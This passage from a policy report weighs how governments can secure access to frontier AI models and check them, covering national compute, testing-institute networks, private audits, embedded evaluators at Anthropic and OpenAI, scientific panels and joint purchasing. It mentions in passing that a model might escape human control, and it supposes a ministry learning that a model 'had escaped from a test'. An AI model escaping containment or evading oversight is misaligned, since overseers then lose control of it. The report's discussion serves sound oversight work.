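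Whether a national system is worth buying depends on how much a government has at stake. If losing its main model would cost a small government $200,000 a day, a 19-day interruption like Fable 5's in June would cost it $3.8 million. If the government expects one such interruption every ten years, its average loss is $380,000 a year. A 64-chip system would cost $400,000 to $600,000 a year over five years, before electricity and staff, so it would not pay for itself. A government with ten times as much at stake would lose an average of $3.8 million a year and could easily justify the system.

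Even the larger government should try the cheapest option first. Anthropic's older models and those of its American competitors kept working throughout June, so a ministry that had already tested one of them could have switched at little cost. This supports Tanner and colleagues' advice for ordinary services. But averages are a poor guide to the worst case. An order that covered every American model, or lasted a year, could do far more damage than the example allows, and a government facing one would have no time to order chips. Hospitals, tax collection and defence should therefore have a fallback, even if it looks wasteful in most years.

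The United States seems to agree. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems. The UAE, by contrast, gained access to large numbers of American chips and now has far more computing power than most states. In return, it accepted American conditions that reduce its freedom to choose its partners, including limits on its cooperation with China.

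Britain has taken roughly the course that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. It is spending £2 billion to expand public computing, has a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies, and employs some of the world's best AI testers. Its leading AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June, but public computing gives the country somewhere to run a substitute.

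A modest national project can also narrow the knowledge gap between a government and its suppliers. A team that runs an open-weight model for a year learns how many chips a service needs, how often it fails and what each answer costs to produce. The government can then compare suppliers' prices with its own figures.

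## Can governments pool expertise or rely on outside auditors?

A state that can't afford its own testing team can share the work with other governments, read the findings of outside auditors or scientists, or negotiate jointly with other buyers. These options cost far less than building a national model. But each needs the cooperation of someone who already has the information or bargaining power, usually a developer or a better-equipped government.

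### What the institutes share with one another

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a statement from the British institute reported in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain became the network's coordinator, and the members agreed to concentrate on the science of testing, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The narrower focus may have helped keep the group together, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree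 on how to run a test.

Members have also tested models jointly. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore then led an exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, using Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The testers found that safeguards were slightly weaker outside English and that people still had to check the work of automatic graders. A third exercise in 2025 examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks.

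Anyone could download the models used in the first two exercises, so the members did not need a developer's permission and had few secrets to protect. Confidential work has involved fewer governments. The American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024, with the developers' consent. No public document appears to give all members a right to the results of such tests.

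Belonging to the network does not guarantee a government access to a model. In April 2026 Britain coordinated the network and the European Commission was a member, but the Commission still spent weeks asking Anthropic for Mythos, which Britain had already tested. British officials may have briefed their European colleagues privately, but they could not hand over the model. They also had reason to be careful about what they shared, because a developer might refuse the next test if its secrets had reached nine other governments.

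Governments outside the network can use what it publishes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* links to a best-practice document that members worked on in Seoul. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. A ministry in a non-member country could use both to check a chatbot before buying it, but would get much less from them without an engineer.

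States with expertise can also gain from sharing it. A British team cannot easily judge whether a model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, but Kenya can supply people who can. Smaller members therefore have something to trade, although it will probably get them help with language tests sooner than access to classified work on biological weapons.

### The case for private auditors

An auditor can examine a developer's secrets and publish only its conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations check developers' safety and security claims this way. The auditors would study the whole company, including models that only its staff use, its computer security and how its executives make safety decisions. They would look for risks from deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects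 such as addiction to AI.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. Level 1 was the best practice when the proposal appeared in January 2026. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

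Brundage and colleagues argue that society should not rely entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. The staffing of the American and European testing bodies supports their argument. But private auditors recruit from the same small group of specialists and lack a government's power to compel access. The EU's AI Act combines the two by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model.

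A company that chooses and pays its auditor can favour a lenient one. The proposal would therefore standardise the terms of engagement, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. It also calls for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for accounting firms after the scandals of the early 2000s. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, though this does not make their argument wrong.

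Brundage and colleagues would give an auditor's full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Everyone else, probably including ministries in dependent states abroad, might see a summary or redacted version. Those states could still benefit from the paper's recommendation to require audits in public procurement. A small state could copy such a clause into its contracts without employing an auditor.

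### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving METR, a nonprofit evaluator, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic financially, but it helps corporate clients adopt Claude and so has an interest in Claude's reputation.

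Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for the study but used free access to Anthropic's models. Over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it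 would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4.

A foreign government could use this estimate to plan when to review its rules or security measures. If it expects them to last four years at the old pace of progress, it might now review them after two. But it could not fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help its competitors advance faster. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them relied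 on redacted evidence.

The assessment still corrected an impression that Anthropic had given. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers without the private version could not know how close the estimate was to 2.

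An evaluator that depends on a company for access can still contradict it publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Stronger rights to publish did not mean fewer redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review but removed nothing from it, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). That review relied solely on the company's internal risk report, while the later team saw much more, so Anthropic had more to redact.

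Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this field is ready for audits. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with settled rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about what it means. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, which supports this objection. A government that reads only an auditor's verdict is relying on one team's judgement about an unsettled question.

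### OpenAI's narrower agreements

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers thought the agreements fell far short of the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

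The terms vary between the organisations. Apollo's appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
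| Access | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Material that Anthropic places in set confidential categories | Confidential material, and staff statements that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms | Confidential material, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

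Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on its premises, and OpenAI decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the published terms do not provide for any government to receive them.

The ban on publishing results about internal models denies governments the information they are least able to get elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Transluce may see such a problem in an unreleased model, but a ministry would not learn of it from Transluce's report.

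Talking to staff is also harder at OpenAI. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages.

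Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly to help the company's researchers, though it also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Even if Goodfire's work is good, it is poorly placed to reassure outsiders about a client that might buy it.

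*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely give companies this time, because an early announcement would help attackers. A government already using the affected model would still want a private warning during the delay.

### Could other governments see the full findings?

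Anthropic's permission, which governments can't buy, is a bigger obstacle than money. METR's eleven weeks amounted to a little over half a year of one person's work. At the $350,000 a year that an American government evaluator costs, the staff time would come to about $185,000, or less than $20,000 each for ten governments sharing the bill. This leaves out METR's management and years of preparation, but even a small ministry could afford several times as much.

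The companies reasonably worry about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators publish, and feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient of a confidential report independently had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, sharing it with ten would create about an 18% chance of a leak that year.

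Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key that let them use public models at its expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

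Some safeguards reduce the risk while still giving outsiders access. Evaluators can work on the company's own machines, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and a foreign official could read a sensitive report in a secure room without taking a copy. Much of what a ministry needs to know is less sensitive. It could learn that a model had escaped from a test, and which of its own systems to check, without seeing how the developer trained the model.

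Other precautions have drawbacks. Reuters says one proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make comparisons harder, and few organisations have METR's experience. METR made such a comparison in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report on all of them. The public report let readers abroad see how the industry as a whole was doing, although the companies had approved which non-public facts appeared in it.

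A developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Doing so would hurt its reputation, because evaluators with the right to describe the limits on their work can tell the public that access has shrunk. But reputation is a weaker protection than law, and a company facing a serious problem might prefer the bad publicity. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Dependent states could offer to help pay in return for a right to confidential briefings.

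The American government may object to sharing information with allies even if a developer agrees. A full report on an American company's unreleased models would interest foreign intelligence services, and the government has already restricted allies' access to such models. It could let allies see warnings and safety findings while keeping the technical evidence in the United States, but no public agreement requires this.

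### What scientific panels can find out

Governments also share scientific advice. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries nominate advisers. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must produce an annual report that summarises research without prescribing policy. The panel's remit excludes military uses.

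Neither can compel a company to disclose anything. They rely on published research and on what developers choose to tell them, so a fact that every developer withholds will be missing from both reports. Climate scientists are in a better position because they can measure the atmosphere without permission from oil companies.

The panels help most when a government has access to the facts but lacks the people to interpret them. An official who reads that a new model "matches experts" at chemistry could consult the safety report to learn what such tests measure and how often their results carry over to real work. The official could then ask the seller better questions without hiring a chemist. Every government gets the same text, and sharing it widely creates little risk of leaks because the reports use public evidence.

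They are less useful in an emergency. The February 2026 safety report came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it could not cover that model. Shorter updates published between editions are meant to reduce such delays, but they too depend on evidence that somebody has released.

The UN panel has the wider membership, which may make its findings more acceptable to governments that distrust a report with British origins. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, so American developers may feel little pressure from their government to help it. Experts from states with strong institutes can share their general knowledge, but sitting on the panel does not entitle them to reveal confidential test results.

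### Buying together

No group of countries appears to have negotiated a joint contract for a frontier model. The nearest AI example is the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the federal government a year's use of their products for $1. These offers are weak evidence of bargaining power, because both companies had a reason to give away a year's service to win a valuable customer.

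Better evidence comes from medicine. Dubois, Lefouili and Straub (2021) studied purchases of 40 important drug molecules in seven low- and middle-income countries. Centralised public buying brought much lower prices, but the saving was smaller where few suppliers competed. Frontier AI has few suppliers, so governments should expect a smaller discount than they would get on a drug that many factories make. They might do better with open-weight models, which many companies can host.

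Joint buyers have already won better terms from cloud companies. European universities buy cloud services through GÉANT, an association of national research networks. Large cloud companies agreed to waive data-transfer fees for these customers, within limits, years before they made similar concessions to Britain's competition regulator.

In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry, which negotiated with Microsoft for about 300,000 public employees, commissioned a technical study of Office. The study found that the software was sending Microsoft detailed data about how individuals used it, without properly informing them. The ministry published the findings and negotiated new privacy terms. In November 2019 Microsoft said it would offer similar terms to its business and public-sector customers worldwide.

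The ministry did not need Microsoft's goodwill to study software it already used, and it had a large contract to bargain with. It also lost nothing when other governments benefited from its work. European privacy law helped, since Microsoft risked penalties if it ignored the findings. A group of small states could commission a similar study of a chatbot's data handling, but not of an unreleased model.

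Ten states that each spend $2 million on AI would together be a $20 million customer. That is still a small account for a frontier developer, though it would justify hiring a good lawyer and an engineer to negotiate for all ten. The group would also have to align its members' contract dates and agree on what to buy. Large states might not join, because they already get better terms alone. They could still help smaller governments, without giving anything up, by letting them see their contracts.

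Sharing prices can hurt the poorest buyers. If every customer can demand the lowest price any other pays, a company may refuse Rwanda a large discount it would otherwise have given, because it would have to offer Germany the same. Countries with similar incomes could avoid this by sharing prices only among themselves. They could still share other terms with everyone, such as notice before a model is retired or a right to incident reports.
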